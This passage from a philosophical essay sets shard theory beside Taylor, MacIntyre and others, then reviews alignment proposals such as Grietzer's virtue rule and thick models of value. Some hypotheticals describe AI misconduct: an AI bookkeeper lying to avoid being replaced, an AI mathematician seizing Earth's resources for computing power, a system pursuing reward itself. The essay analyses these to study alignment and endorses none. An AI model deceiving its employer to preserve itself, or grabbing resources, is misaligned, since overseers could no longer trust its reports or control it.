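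This formula is only an illustration, and real reflection may be less biased. If people who started from very different positions nearly always reached the same conclusion, that would be better evidence that they were getting something right. But Huck's whole town agreed about slavery, so agreement isn't enough either. Anyone who relies on reflection also has to distinguish it from pressure, flattery and rationalisation, which is hard to do without already judging some ways of thinking to be better than others.

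Taylor wrote in 1976 that when people put their values into words, they try to be faithful to a largely inarticulate sense of what is important. A shard theorist could identify this sense with the shards a person has never described. Ruthenis similarly treats a person's self-image as a model of their shards, and this model can be accurate or mistaken. On this reading, Nadia was wrong to talk of tact because the word misrepresented what she cared about, and shard theory captures much of what Taylor meant.

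Shard theory doesn't capture all of Taylor's account, because Taylor also thought that someone's sense of what is important can be blind or insensitive. A callous man might describe his own sense of what is important with perfect accuracy, and it would still be insensitive. According to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, Taylor went further in *Sources of the Self* (1989), where he held that people can judge their desires by the standards they use in strong evaluation, and that these standards are independent of their desires and choices. No shard can play this role, since shards are among the things these standards are meant to judge.

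Taylor then has to explain what the standards are. His main argument is that people can't make sense of their own lives without relying on them. When Nadia asks herself whether she was a coward, she is thinking about the meeting and what she owed Tom, and she can't treat the answer as simply a matter of which shard is strongest. This seems to describe how people deliberate, but people might be unable to do without a false belief. A shard theorist can therefore deny that independent standards exist, but must then accept that Nadia's second judgement of herself is no truer than her first, except where she had misread the facts or her motives.

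### Does reflection produce a utility function?

Some alignment researchers also think that shard theory doesn't explain enough about reflection, but they expect reflection to have quite different results. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum discussion, one commenter calls shard theory a better theory of animals than of adult human motivation. The commenter accepts that it describes how people usually work and how current language models make decisions. But they think that a more intelligent and reflective system will by default become a maximiser of some goal, and may pursue reward itself once it understands what reward is. Taylor could accept the comparison with animals for nearly the opposite reason, since he regards a person who merely maximises satisfaction as impossibly shallow.

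Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, calls the process "value systematization". A person comes to see several of their values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, someone who cares about her friends and feels sorry for strangers in trouble may decide that both are forms of concern for everyone's welfare. If she keeps simplifying her values, she may become a utilitarian.

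Ruthenis has a more detailed account. He notes that people can change their behaviour very quickly when an argument convinces them. Someone who has eaten pork since childhood may stop after reading that pigs are sentient, although any shard that this created would be new and weak. He infers that people have a planner that can overrule individual shards, and that its job is to satisfy all of them as well as possible. If *v<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is how well a plan *x* satisfies shard *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that shard's weight, the planner tries to maximise

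$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(x)$$

People also seem to want this kind of consistency. They don't want to keep changing their minds about which career to follow or whom to marry, and they try to work out what they want so that they can stick to it. Pope thinks the full calculation is too large for anyone to do, but a person might still approximate it.

The formula leaves out a step that Ruthenis himself considers difficult. Many shards are only habits or reactions, so the planner has to decide what each of them is a preference *for*. He gives the example of a person who is afraid of spiders. She might treat the fear as an unwanted reaction or as a genuine dislike of spiders. Suppose that satisfying this shard is worth 4, that therapy costs 1 and that moving to a flat without spiders costs 3:

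| How she interprets the fear | Value of therapy | Value of moving |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to stop being afraid | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| She wants to live away from spiders | 0 − 1 = −1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

The shard has the same weight in both rows, but on one interpretation she should have therapy and on the other she should move house. She has to interpret the fear before she can write down the utility function, so she can't use the function to choose an interpretation. Ruthenis accepts that there is often more than one valid interpretation. He gives a similar example of someone brought up with strict moral habits, who might regard them as duties or as useful ways of making people happy.

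Ruthenis and Taylor therefore agree that people don't simply read their values off their desires. They disagree about whether anything stays fixed while people reflect. Ruthenis thinks the planner always aims to satisfy its shards, even in someone who loses or acquires a religion. Taylor describes a more radical kind of reflection in which a person can question any standard, including the idea that she should satisfy her desires as fully as possible. He compares it to working on a philosophical problem, where the philosopher starts with a badly formed question and hopes to end up answering one she couldn't have asked at the beginning.

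The same forum discussion cites a list of nine theses attributed to shard theory, including that the more agentic shards will seize power. One participant was unsure whether the theory is meant to hold only until this happens. This matters for adults, who have presumably been reflecting for years. If their shards had already settled into one consistent set of goals, it would be hard to explain why people still avoid the sweets aisle.

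Simplifying one's values can also destroy the evidence that something has gone wrong. The man who gives up worrying about dignity and counts cholesterol instead has made his values simpler and more consistent. Normally a shard theorist could say he has simplified too far if some of his other shards still weigh against the result, as they do when people imagine a world of permanent bliss. But in Taylor's example the new description removes the man's shame, so he feels no objection. His friends may still think, perhaps rightly, that he has lost something, but he would have to learn it from them.

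## Can shard theory account for values that belong to a community?

The man who learned to count cholesterol instead of worrying about his dignity didn't feel the loss, so he could learn of it only from his friends. A shard theorist can treat the friends as part of the man's surroundings. Their remarks may activate some of his shards, and their approval may strengthen others. MacIntyre gives other people a larger role, because he thinks that some of the things most worth wanting exist only in activities that people do together, and that the standards for these activities don't belong to any single participant.

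### Candy for chess

MacIntyre calls these activities practices. In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an article taken from *After Virtue*, he adds that a practice's standards of excellence partly define it, and that trying to meet them extends people's abilities and their ideas of what the activity is for. Chess, football, architecture, farming, physics and family life are practices in this sense, but tic-tac-toe, throwing a football skilfully, bricklaying and planting turnips are not. Some critics have asked why he excludes bricklaying, but the main idea doesn't depend on this example.

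To explain internal goods, which people can get only by taking part in a practice, MacIntyre imagines a very intelligent seven-year-old who has no particular wish to play chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week, and another 50 cents' worth for winning. The adult always plays so that winning is difficult but possible for the child.

While candy is the child's only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if cheating will work. Suppose the child wins three honest games in ten, is sure to win by cheating, and gets no candy at all if caught. If *d* is the chance of being caught, cheating brings more candy on average when

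$$100(1-d) > 50 + 0.3 \times 50 = 65, \quad\text{so when}\quad d < 0.35$$

The adult can give the child a reason to play honestly by watching the board more closely. But that reason has nothing to do with chess, and would apply equally to a child who was paid to do well in spelling tests.

MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually discover what chess itself offers, which he describes as a particular kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. The child will then have a reason to try to excel in whatever way the game demands. A child who cheats at this stage defeats himself or herself, not the adult. Sneaking a bishop back onto the board, even unnoticed, doesn't help someone who wants to find a winning combination.

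MacIntyre calls the goods particular to chess internal partly because people can describe them only with examples from chess or a similar game, and partly because only people with experience of playing can recognise them. External goods, such as candy, money and fame, always end up as somebody's property, and usually one person's gain leaves less for others. By contrast, he says, everyone involved in cricket was better off when W. G. Grace changed the art of batting.

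A shard theorist would also begin with the candy, because sugar triggers reward. If the child wins after noticing that a knight could attack the king and queen at once, reward strengthens the habit of looking for such moves. Finding one may then become rewarding in itself, because it often comes before a win. Eventually the child works through chess puzzles on a train when no one is offering candy. Reward from sugar has produced influences that steer the child towards chess, much as it led the baby to want juice.

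Both accounts explain why the candy stops mattering, but the shard theorist's explains more about how. MacIntyre says only that we may hope "there will come a time" when the child sees the point of the game. A shard theorist can add that whether that happens depends on what the child is thinking about when the reward arrives. A child who pictures the candy throughout the game may end up caring mostly about candy, and one who wins the early games by cheating may become a habitual cheat.

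Prizes can also make people less interested in an activity. In 1973, the psychologist Mark Lepper and two colleagues reported an experiment with nursery-school children who already liked drawing. Those who drew for a promised certificate later spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had been offered nothing. A simple version of shard theory, in which reward strengthens whatever led to it, would have predicted more drawing. A shard theorist can explain the result by saying that the promise kept the certificate on the children's minds.

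### What is wrong with a stolen pawn?

A hypothetical boy, Leo, cheated when he first played chess, and nobody noticed. He no longer needs candy and plays whenever he can. Influences formed by his past wins steer him towards checkmate, and they favour a clever sacrifice and a stolen pawn about equally. A complete description of these influences would explain why he steals the pawn, but it would give no grounds for calling the theft a failure. MacIntyre can say that Leo hasn't achieved what he set out to, since winning with a stolen pawn isn't excellence at chess.

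A shard theorist could reply that Leo knows the rules and may have another shard that bids against breaking them. But he would be cheating even without such a shard. A better reply is that the rules of chess are in a book and anyone can compare them with Leo's moves, so the shard theorist doesn't have to derive them from anybody's brain.

This reply is enough to identify the illegal move. But Leo's moves also break the rules of draughts, and no one counts that as a failure. The rules of chess apply to him because he has sat down to play chess with someone, and chess players hold each other to those rules. A shard theorist needs this social fact, as well as the book and Leo's shards, to explain why his move is a failure.

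A practice's standards of excellence go beyond its rules. MacIntyre says that entering a practice means accepting that its standards have authority and that one's own performance falls short of them. Someone new to music who trusts his own taste will never learn to hear what is good in Bartók's last quartets. The standards can also change. Medieval painters made the faces of saints as icons, and likeness wasn't a consideration. Some Flemish and German painters of the fifteenth century tried to show what a particular person looked like. Rembrandt, in MacIntyre's view, combined the two and produced a new kind of icon. A patron who rewarded only likeness would have encouraged the best work of one period, but that criterion would not have specified what painters later found worth doing.

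In *Practice, Reason, and the Good*, Bernacchio and Sinnicks argue that practices give people standards separate from what they happen to want. A basketball player who watches videos of Stephen Curry may learn that her favourite way of shooting isn't good enough, however much she likes it. Frankfurt's theory of desires about desires lacks such standards. Bernacchio and Sinnicks cite MacIntyre's complaint that it leaves no room for good reasons to care about something one does not yet care about. For strong evaluation, a practice can supply a standard that is not just another of the person's own desires or shards.

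But the existence of a practice doesn't show that its standards are worth following. Bernacchio and Sinnicks discuss traditional banking, which may have had internal goods that bankers understood and valued. An outsider could still say that efficiency and economic growth matter more, and the bankers couldn't answer by saying they were good at banking. MacIntyre wrote in 2007 that his original account, based on practices, traditions and the stories of people's lives, was "bound to be inadequate" without an account of human nature.

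The anthropologist James Laidlaw raises a different worry in *Can We Be Both Modern and Virtuous?* (2016). He accepts that a good chess player needs strategic intelligence, whatever anyone feels about it. But he describes a practice's standards as historical products, "ultimately arbitrary perhaps", and notes that learning them requires submission to the people who speak for them. He thinks MacIntyre's later books become increasingly authoritarian. A village that enjoys cruel jokes may have demanding standards for telling them, and a newcomer who submits to those standards will become better at cruelty.

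### Rulers and ballot boxes

Wittgenstein and Taylor both give reasons to think that the meaning of what people do depends on more than what each of them has learned separately. If they are right, a practice is more than a large number of people with similar shards.

Wittgenstein's regress of rules showed that people must at some point apply a rule without consulting another. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, he adds that people who communicate have to agree in their judgements as well as their definitions. He illustrates this with measurement. Suppose everyone in a town accepts the same definition of a metre and owns an accurate ruler. One woman measures a table and gets 1.2 metres, her neighbour gets 3, and when she tries again she gets 0.7. If this happened with every object, the townspeople wouldn't be disagreeing about lengths, because that requires a practice of measuring and they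 wouldn't have one.

Wittgenstein replies to the objection that agreement decides what is true by saying that people agree in the language they use, and what they say in it is true or false. Their agreement therefore doesn't decide how long a table is. A town whose people agree when they measure tables can still be wrong about the height of a mountain. Similarly, two people can argue about whether a joke was cruel only because they agree about many clearer cases.

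A shard theorist can accept all of this. People with similar brains and similar upbringings tend to make similar judgements, and the example of the rulers requires only that. Some philosophers take Wittgenstein to mean that without a community there is no difference between following a rule and merely thinking you are following it. Others think that even a lifelong castaway could keep a tally of the days and get it wrong. Unless the first view is right, Wittgenstein's argument shows that people need similar responses to share a language, but not that they share anything more.

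Taylor goes further in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971). He criticises political scientists who described a country's political culture by recording each citizen's beliefs, feelings and judgements. Researchers can use such a survey to find out how many people voted Liberal and what they think of the Liberals. But the researchers take for granted that these people were voting, and Taylor wants to know what voting involves.

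Marking a piece of paper and dropping it into a box counts as voting only if the papers together produce a decision, by a simple majority or some other criterion. People must also be able to tell a valid vote from an invalid one, and a real choice from a forced one. Taylor compares these distinctions to what John Searle calls constitutive rules. Without the rules for how the queen moves, someone could still push a piece of wood around a board, but they would not be playing chess. The game would still be chess without the rule that players must say "j'adoube" (French for "I adjust") when they touch a piece they don't intend to move.

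Taylor's other main example is negotiation. Bargaining in bad faith makes sense only where separate parties with their own aims choose to deal with each other. According to reports that Taylor cites, people in traditional Japanese villages discussed their differences but placed great value on unanimous decisions. If they had split into two parties, each pushing for the best terms it could get, they would have thought their consensus had broken down. Taylor admits that this picture is simplified. If it is roughly right, though, a villager could mislead his neighbours but could not bargain in bad faith, because the villagers had no practice of bargaining. Taylor concludes that the meanings and norms of such practices are "not just in the minds of the actors", even if the goals and resentments people bring to a negotiation are their own.

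He distinguishes this from agreement of opinion. He says the two sides in the Reformation and the American Civil War fought so bitterly partly because each fully understood the other. He also distinguishes beliefs that many people hold from what he calls common meanings. Almost everyone might be susceptible to a certain kind of beauty while only a few market researchers know it. In Quebec, by contrast, the survival of a French-speaking identity is a point of reference in all public debates. People there share the aspiration to preserve that identity, and sharing it is itself something they do together.

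Whether someone has voted does not depend only on their shards. Ines marks a cross beside a candidate's name in an election. In another country, Rosa does the same, with the same hopes and the same satisfaction afterwards, but her government has secretly cancelled the election and will burn the ballot papers. Only Ines has voted, although their shards could be exactly alike.

A shard theorist could reply that a theory of the brain isn't meant to say who has voted. This seems right if shard theory explains only why people act as they do, but Pope and Turner also offer it as an account of what people value. Rosa values having a vote and would be outraged to learn what happened, however satisfied she felt at the time. Shard theorists can allow for this, since on their account the baby wants real juice and not the sensation of having drunk some. But juice would exist even if nobody had a concept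 of it, whereas a vote exists only because many people treat certain marks on paper as votes. Shard theory can therefore explain how Rosa came to care about voting, but explaining what she cares about requires an account of society.

### Riding a bicycle in traffic

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thinks that Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" covers several different things. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides it into three kinds:

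| Kind of tacit knowledge | Why people don't state it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | They could describe it, but nobody has made the effort | A laboratory's trick for getting a laser to work |
| Somatic | Their bodies can do it, but they can't describe how | Balancing on a bicycle |
| Collective | It belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do | Riding the bicycle through traffic |

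A cyclist in traffic has to judge whether a driver's wave means "go ahead" or "get out of the way", and the answer may differ in another city. Knowing how to balance doesn't help with this. Collins thinks that engineers could in principle give a machine somatic knowledge, because the limits of human bodies and brains are what make it hard to describe. He thinks they would have to find a way to make the machine a member of society before they could give it collective knowledge.

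Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book, reports that Collins locates collective tacit knowledge in society, whose members' brains are connected in a way comparable to the neurons in one brain. On this view, the individual is a kind of parasite who draws on society's knowledge. Someone who returns home after thirty years abroad can still ride a bicycle, but her knowledge of slang may be out of date, even though nothing has gone wrong in her brain.

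Collins complained that Dreyfus had emphasised the body at the expense of society. In a 1996 review of *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he discussed Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and had hardly ever used her hands, but she spoke intelligently about the world because people had talked and read to her. Collins took this as evidence that someone can learn a community's way of understanding things mainly through conversation. Dreyfus thought her body still mattered, because having feelings and being able to move around let her share some of other people's experience.

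Collins's complaint is about emphasis, since Dreyfus also thought that people learn what matters from their culture. Still, an engineer who perfectly reproduced Dreyfus's account of skilled coping in one person might leave out what Collins considers most important. This affects the comparison with shard theory because Pope and Turner's three assumptions also describe what happens in a single brain.

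Language models are a difficult case for Collins. Language is one of his main examples of collective knowledge, and the models use it fluently even though they learned it by predicting text, not by growing up among people. He could say that they are parasites too, since people wrote the text. But that would mean a learner can acquire much collective knowledge without being a full member of the society it comes from.

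### Does it matter who gives the feedback?

Shard theorists give other people a role in how a person's values form. In CHAI's example, a friend's smile triggers the reward that builds a friendship-shard. Readers of Pope and Turner's 2022 post argued about whether this is enough to account for values that belong to a community.

One of these readers asked how the theory would help with alignment. The reader suggested that people become cooperative because their society gives them feedback they have to follow. This feedback lets cooperative shards grow, the reader argued, but it might not work on beings much more powerful than the people around them. One of the post's authors replied that feedback from other people probably causes reinforcement events in a person's brain, which make the person a little more sociable and considerate. On this view, the reinforcement has the same effect whether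 or not it comes from people of roughly equal power, so alignment researchers should work out how to give AI systems good reinforcement events.

The reply is plausible as a claim about causes. Other people can change a child's brain only through the child's experiences, so a machine that delivered the same experiences at the same moments would presumably have the same effect. But somebody has to choose the moments. Suppose a boy gives his sister his dessert only because a visitor is watching. His mother sees why he did it and doesn't praise him. To withhold praise in the same cases, the machine would need her ability to tell generosity from showing off. Calling the reinforcement "good" assumes this ability without explaining it.

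The reader also worried that reinforcement could teach deception, and gave the example of a programmer who says openly that a product may have a security flaw. This alarms users, and their reaction discourages the programmer from speaking up again. The shard theorist agreed that something in this situation encourages deception but thought the reader's conclusion was far too broad.

MacIntyre could say the programmer was punished for doing the job well, because good engineering includes honesty about faults. He warns that this can happen in any practice. Medicine needs hospitals and physics needs laboratories, and these institutions have to raise money and hand out power and status. People in a practice therefore need justice, courage and truthfulness to keep the institution's rewards from corrupting the practice. Shard theory predicts that the programmer will probably become quieter, which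 may well be correct. But a shard theorist has to bring in the standards of engineering to say that the reaction taught the programmer the wrong lesson.

Another participant pointed out that growing up in a society isn't enough to make someone considerate, since high-functioning sociopaths live among the same people as everyone else and don't develop the same concern for others. The participant thought innate rewards explain much of the difference, and added that nobody knows exactly what those rewards are. This is a problem for the reader who emphasized feedback so heavily, and for any engineer who hopes to copy the process.

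Another commenter agreed with much of shard theory but thought it had the wrong starting point. In this commenter's view, human values mostly come from a long process of social construction, shaped by innate drives and by what large groups need to hold together. People learn these values as webs of associated words, much as a language model learns from text, and then connect the abstract words to things they already feel. For example, a child may learn from stories that traitors deserve contempt, years before she knows anyone who could betray her.

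A shard theorist asked for examples because the comment had given none. Words may also matter less than the comment suggests. People can easily value a word's meaning in one sense but not another, and some people care deeply about things they find hard to put into words.

Still, the comment probably describes values such as patriotism better than the juice example does. Pope and Turner could accept much of it, since they already assume that the brain learns by prediction as well as reward. But the comment is about where values come from, and a social origin doesn't make a value common in Taylor's sense. A child could learn contempt for traitors from her community and then hold it entirely by herself.

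### Are there only separate habits?

The best defence of the individualist view comes from Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science (not Alex Turner). In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), he criticises theorists who say that members of a community act alike because they share a practice. These theorists seem to mean that each member has the same thing inside them, such as a set of assumptions. Nobody can observe it, so the theorists infer it from what people do.

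Stephen Turner objects that similar behaviour can have different causes. Two children may both say that 7 × 8 is 56, one because she memorised it and the other because he added 7 to 49. Turner also asks how a hidden, shared practice could get from one person to another. A pupil can observe only what her teacher does and says. She has to develop habits from her own series of examples and corrections, and they may not match his. Turner concludes that there are only separately acquired habits, similar enough for people to get along.

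Shard theorists could adopt this argument almost unchanged. It also fits what they say about reward, because feedback can make people's habits converge without their sharing a rule. Suppose that people often meet in a narrow corridor, and that a fraction *x* of them keep to the right. Someone who keeps right will pass the next person smoothly with probability *x*, and someone who keeps left with probability 1 − *x*. If passing smoothly is rewarding, reward favours keeping right whenever

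$$x > 1 - x, \quad\text{so whenever}\quad x > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If 60 people out of 100 keep right at first, their success will tend to strengthen the habit, and the other 40 will gradually change sides. In the end nearly everyone keeps right, although nobody stated a rule and each person learned from their own collisions.

Anyone who believes that meanings exist in practices has to explain how those meanings affect what individuals do, if not through individuals' habits. Collins seems aware of the difficulty. *Tacit Knowledge: Between Habit and Presupposition* (2014) reports that he describes his account as one for the "ontologically bashful", which presumably means that he doesn't want to commit himself to the kind of collective consciousness the sociologist Émile Durkheim believed in.

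The corridor example shows how a regularity could arise, but a regularity isn't necessarily a standard. A woman who keeps left will bump into people, but she does something wrong only if people treat keeping right as what one ought to do. Stephen Turner can reply that people also acquire habits of frowning and complaining when someone keeps left, and that describing these habits leaves nothing to explain. He then has to say what distinguishes a justified complaint from a merely common one, or argue that the distinction is an illusion.

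### "J'adoube"

Joseph Rouse, a philosopher of science, agrees with Stephen Turner that a practice is not a hidden thing that causes people to act alike. In articles published in 2007, he argues that a practice is held together by how its participants hold one another's actions to account. They correct each other, imitate each other, ask for reasons and object to the reasons they get, and each of these responses is also open to correction. Rouse calls this mutual accountability. It doesn't require people to have the same habits, or even to agree about what the practice requires.

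Suppose Mira is playing in a chess tournament. She says "j'adoube", which lets her adjust a piece without having to move it, and straightens her bishop. Her opponent, Jonas, doesn't hear her and insists that she has to move the bishop. The arbiter believes him, and she loses it. In another game, Petra carelessly touches her bishop without saying anything, and the arbiter makes the same ruling. The penalty is equally unpleasant for both women and might make both of them touch fewer pieces in future. It could be the same reinforcement event in both games, even though the arbiter corrected Petra and wronged Mira, who had followed the rules.

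If someone at the next table heard Mira speak, the arbiter should reverse the decision, and Jonas may owe her an apology. A shard theorist can treat the reversal as another reinforcement event. If nobody else heard her, no such event takes place, but the ruling is still wrong. Rouse can say it is wrong because the arbiter's decision has to fit the rules and what happened, just as Mira's move did.

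Rouse's account leaves open what makes a correction right when no one has final authority. He says that what a practice requires is never fully settled, and that people work it out as they go on. This fits the history of portrait painting quite well. It is less helpful in a village where everyone enjoys the cruel joke and nobody objects. Outsiders or later generations may object, but Rouse still has to explain why they would be right and the villagers wrong. MacIntyre's later appeal to human nature is one attempt to deal with this problem, but it needs its own defence.

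Rouse and MacIntyre also have to explain how a baby with a few reflexes becomes someone who can hold others to account. Pope and Turner offer the beginnings of an answer, since a child who is often corrected will learn to predict corrections and may start making them herself. Their account would need to be extended to people who dispute the corrections they receive. If the penalty only taught Mira to avoid penalties, she would keep her hands off the pieces and say nothing. But she might appeal, even though she has no witness and expects to lose. A shard theorist can suggest that she has a fairness-shard that bids for the appeal. That could explain why she protests, but her protest is about the ruling, and the appeals committee can decide whether she is right without knowing anything about her shards.

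## Which alignment proposals put practices, reasons and norms back in?

An appeals committee can decide Mira's case by comparing the rules of chess with what happened at the board. An engineer who wants an AI system to respect standards like these has to turn them into something the system can learn from, such as a score, a set of examples or a list of written values. Several researchers have tried to do this without reducing the standards to somebody's preferences. Of these, Peli Grietzer, who worked on the maze study, has the closest link to shard theory.

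### Promoting honesty honestly

In 2023, Grietzer published *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, a short post that borrows from shard theory's vocabulary. He asked how an AI system could care about qualities such as honesty, niceness or corrigibility (a willingness to let people correct it). If the system wants as much honesty as possible over its lifetime, it may lie or seize power now to stop people from making it less honest later. If it only obeys a ban such as "never lie", it may find ways round the ban, and the ban gives it no reason to volunteer information.

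Grietzer proposes values of the form "promote x x-ingly". People who promote peace peacefully care about future peace, but they pursue it by acting peacefully now. He describes how a shard with such a value would behave. Every action *a* gets a rating *x*(*a*) for how far it has the quality, and the shard's value for the action is the sum of two terms. He states this in words, but it can be written as

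$$V(a) = f\big(x(a)\big) + g\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid a]\big)$$

where *X* is the total amount of the quality in the agent's later actions. Both *f* and *g* have upper limits, and the limit on *g* is lower.

For example, let the limits be 10 and 2. An AI bookkeeper finds that it has entered a payment twice. If it admits this, its employer may replace it, and it will have few further chances to be honest. If it lies, it will probably keep the job for years and be honest the rest of the time. Let *f* be the rating itself, and let *g* = 2*X*/(*X* + 100), which approaches 2 as *X* grows:

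| What the bookkeeper does | Honesty now | Future honesty, *X* | Capped value of *X* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the mistake at once | 9 | 50 | 0.67 | 9.67 |
| Admits it an hour later, after setting up a log that will expose later mistakes | 8.5 | 300 | 1.50 | 10.00 |
| Lies and keeps the job | 1 | 1,000 | 1.82 | 2.82 |

A system that only added up honesty would lie, because lying scores 1,001 and the other options score 59 and 308.5. Under Grietzer's rule, the bookkeeper sets up the log, giving up a little honesty now for much more later. Future honesty can add at most 2 points, so the lie could never score above 3, however much honesty it led to later. The size of the second limit matters, because if it were 20 and the bookkeeper had no way to set up a log, lying would beat an immediate admission by 19.2 to 15.7.

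The rule is itself a utility function, and Grietzer accepts that any pattern of behaviour can be rewritten as one, as Shah's recipe does. He objects to agents that care little about their own actions as long as the world turns out the same.

### Good mathematics leads to more of it

Following Grietzer's rule would be a disadvantage if honest actions usually led to less honesty. He therefore expects a shard that follows the rule to become powerful only if the quality is "self-promoting", meaning that acting with more of it now usually leads to more of it later. For honesty, this requires that rewarding some honest actions makes the system more honest in new situations, and that honest actions produce the means for further honest actions.

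He gives the example of a person who dreams of being a great stage actor. She could first become President of the United States and then choose any director she wanted. Or she could act well in a regional theatre, attract better directors and learn from them. The second route works because acting well builds the skills and reputation that better acting requires.

In February 2026, Grietzer developed the idea in *After Orthogonality*, a much longer essay in The Gradient. He replaced the vocabulary of shards with an idea of practices inspired by MacIntyre. He now argues that rational people fit their actions to practices such as mathematics, art or friendship, rather than directing them at final goals. The decision rule is almost the same as in the 2023 version, but it now describes a whole agent committed to a quality instead of one shard among several.

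The essay's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao's writing on what makes mathematics good. Tao listed qualities such as elegance, rigour and clarity, but thought the best work also belongs to a larger story that generates further good work. He noticed that mathematics with one of these qualities tends to lead to mathematics with the others. For instance, a strong theorem with a clumsy proof may prompt someone to look for a clearer proof, and a definition invented for that proof may prove useful elsewhere.

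Grietzer thinks that when several apparent values keep producing one another, people were probably right to care about the whole those values belong to. Someone who separates means from ends could instead conclude that only the theorems and proofs matter, and that belonging to a larger story is just a good way to get them. Grietzer points out that people often defend quantum physics by mentioning its applications, without meaning that the applications are all that matters about it.

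In the essay, Grietzer applies the self-promoting condition to practices. Among mathematical actions, those that are best as mathematics must also be roughly the best for the future of mathematics. Grietzer says "roughly" because a billionaire might promise mathematicians 100 billion dollars if a famous colleague does some long division by hand. The restriction to mathematical actions is needed because robbing a bank might also pay for a lot of research.

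A consequentialist could object that anyone who cares about honesty should care how much of it there is. Refusing to tell one lie that would prevent a thousand others looks like a concern for one's own moral purity. Grietzer replies that acting well also protects a practice from people's mistakes about its future. If scientists spread their beliefs by any effective means, the confident ones would use fraud and bribery. When they submit their work to other scientists instead, nobody can direct science according to a private forecast. He adds that a system that ruthlessly maximised future kindness would probably not produce what people mean by kindness. This reply is good where an AI system may have slightly misunderstood kindness or honesty, but weaker when the consequences are obvious, as when a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding.

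Whether a quality meets the condition also depends on the surroundings. The programmer who learned to keep quiet about security flaws worked in a place where honesty did not promote itself. Grietzer acknowledges that some bad qualities do. In a village that enjoys cruel jokes, for example, each successful joke encourages the next. So the condition may help explain why a quality lasts, but it can't show that the quality is worth having.

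### Who rates the painting?

One commenter on the 2023 post thought "promote x x-ingly" was circular. Grietzer answered by pointing to the rule, which is not circular as long as there is an independent way to rate actions. In the later essay, he compares good mathematics to health. A healthy tiger will probably still be a healthy tiger in five minutes, and the same is true of a healthy human. This doesn't explain how the two differ, so the content of the rating has to come from somewhere else.

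For MacIntyre, the judgment of what counts as good work in a practice comes from the people who take part in it and argue about its standards. Grietzer agrees, and quotes Tao's remark that mathematicians should keep debating what counts as good work in their field. But Grietzer's decision rule contains only a number for each action. In an appendix about training, Grietzer suggests that a language model could supply the first ratings. Engineers could then use the trained system to build a better rater, ask human experts whether it captures the quality being rated more accurately, and repeat.

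The experts can therefore correct the rating between rounds of training, but it stays fixed during each round. A portrait-painting system rated only on likeness would have almost no reason to attempt what Rembrandt achieved beyond likeness. The limits don't protect against a faulty rating either. If a frank admission scores 9 and a half-truth fools the rater into giving it 10, the bookkeeper will normally choose the half-truth.

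The rule is also narrower than the slogan, because it counts only the agent's own future actions. A bookkeeper that taught ten colleagues to admit their mistakes would get no credit for their honesty. In a footnote, Grietzer suggests a third term for everyone else's future actions. Even then, other people would count only as further sources of honesty, and a colleague who told the bookkeeper that it had misunderstood what honesty requires would have no special standing. The rule therefore keeps MacIntyre's connection between means and ends but replaces the community's standards with a rating, although the rest of the essay keeps more of those standards.

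Another difficulty is deciding where a practice stops. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is still doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. The same question applies to an AI mathematician, which might search the web for new papers or take over the Earth's resources to get more computing power. He suggests treating such outside help as a "support practice" with its own standards, just as a couples' therapist serves a relationship without being part of it. But a therapist AI on Mars might strip the Earth for resources that would make it a better therapist.

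Grietzer proposes that an agent should act kindly, honestly and respectfully in every practice. This makes safety depend on the qualities that are hardest to rate, and raises the question of what the agent should do when those qualities conflict. McDowell thought that nobody can fully separate kindness from fairness, but Grietzer defers the question of the unity of the virtues. If engineers score each virtue separately and add up the scores, they will be doing the weighing that McDowell rejected.

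Grietzer reports no experiment. In 2023, he said he didn't know whether ordinary reward for honest actions would produce a shard with this structure, even for a suitable quality. Researchers could test this by training a system on honest actions, then giving it chances to lie that would lead to more and more honesty later. A related proposal, *Aligning to Virtues*, concedes that virtues give AI systems more leeway, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked.

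### Asking people what they pay attention to

Grietzer leaves open what should go into the ratings. One way to find out is to ask people what they care about and why. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions of values that include more than a ranking. They point out that a person who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or giving in to pressure, and the ranking is the same either way.

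They also criticise developers who rely on short written principles. For example, if a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful doesn't determine whether the chatbot should give the answers so that the student passes or refuse so that the student learns.

Proponents of thick models compare them to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without deciding what people say. A thick model might count something as a value only if people see it as part of living well, not merely as a means to something else. It might count something as a norm only if a real community holds its members to it. Following Taylor, it might also count a change in someone's values as an improvement only if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. With a rule like this, engineers could try to distinguish people who have learned something from people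 worn down by an addictive product.

"Full-stack" refers to the institutions around an AI system. In the proposal's example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement figures for a platform and then quarterly revenue for investors. MacIntyre similarly worried that the rewards hospitals and laboratories offer could corrupt the practices those institutions support.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents the best-developed example of a thick model, a method tried with 500 Americans. Following Taylor, it defines values as criteria for choosing that aren't merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open, which is merely instrumental, and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, which reflects a value.

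Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and the third from someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. An interviewer program running on GPT-4 asked participants what they would pay attention to in replying. If someone answered with a slogan, it asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, or when the person had last acted on it. It then summarised the answers as criteria on a "values card", such as whether the reply could help the girl find people with more life experience. By the researchers' count, 97% of participants got a card, including some who had started from "abortion is murder".

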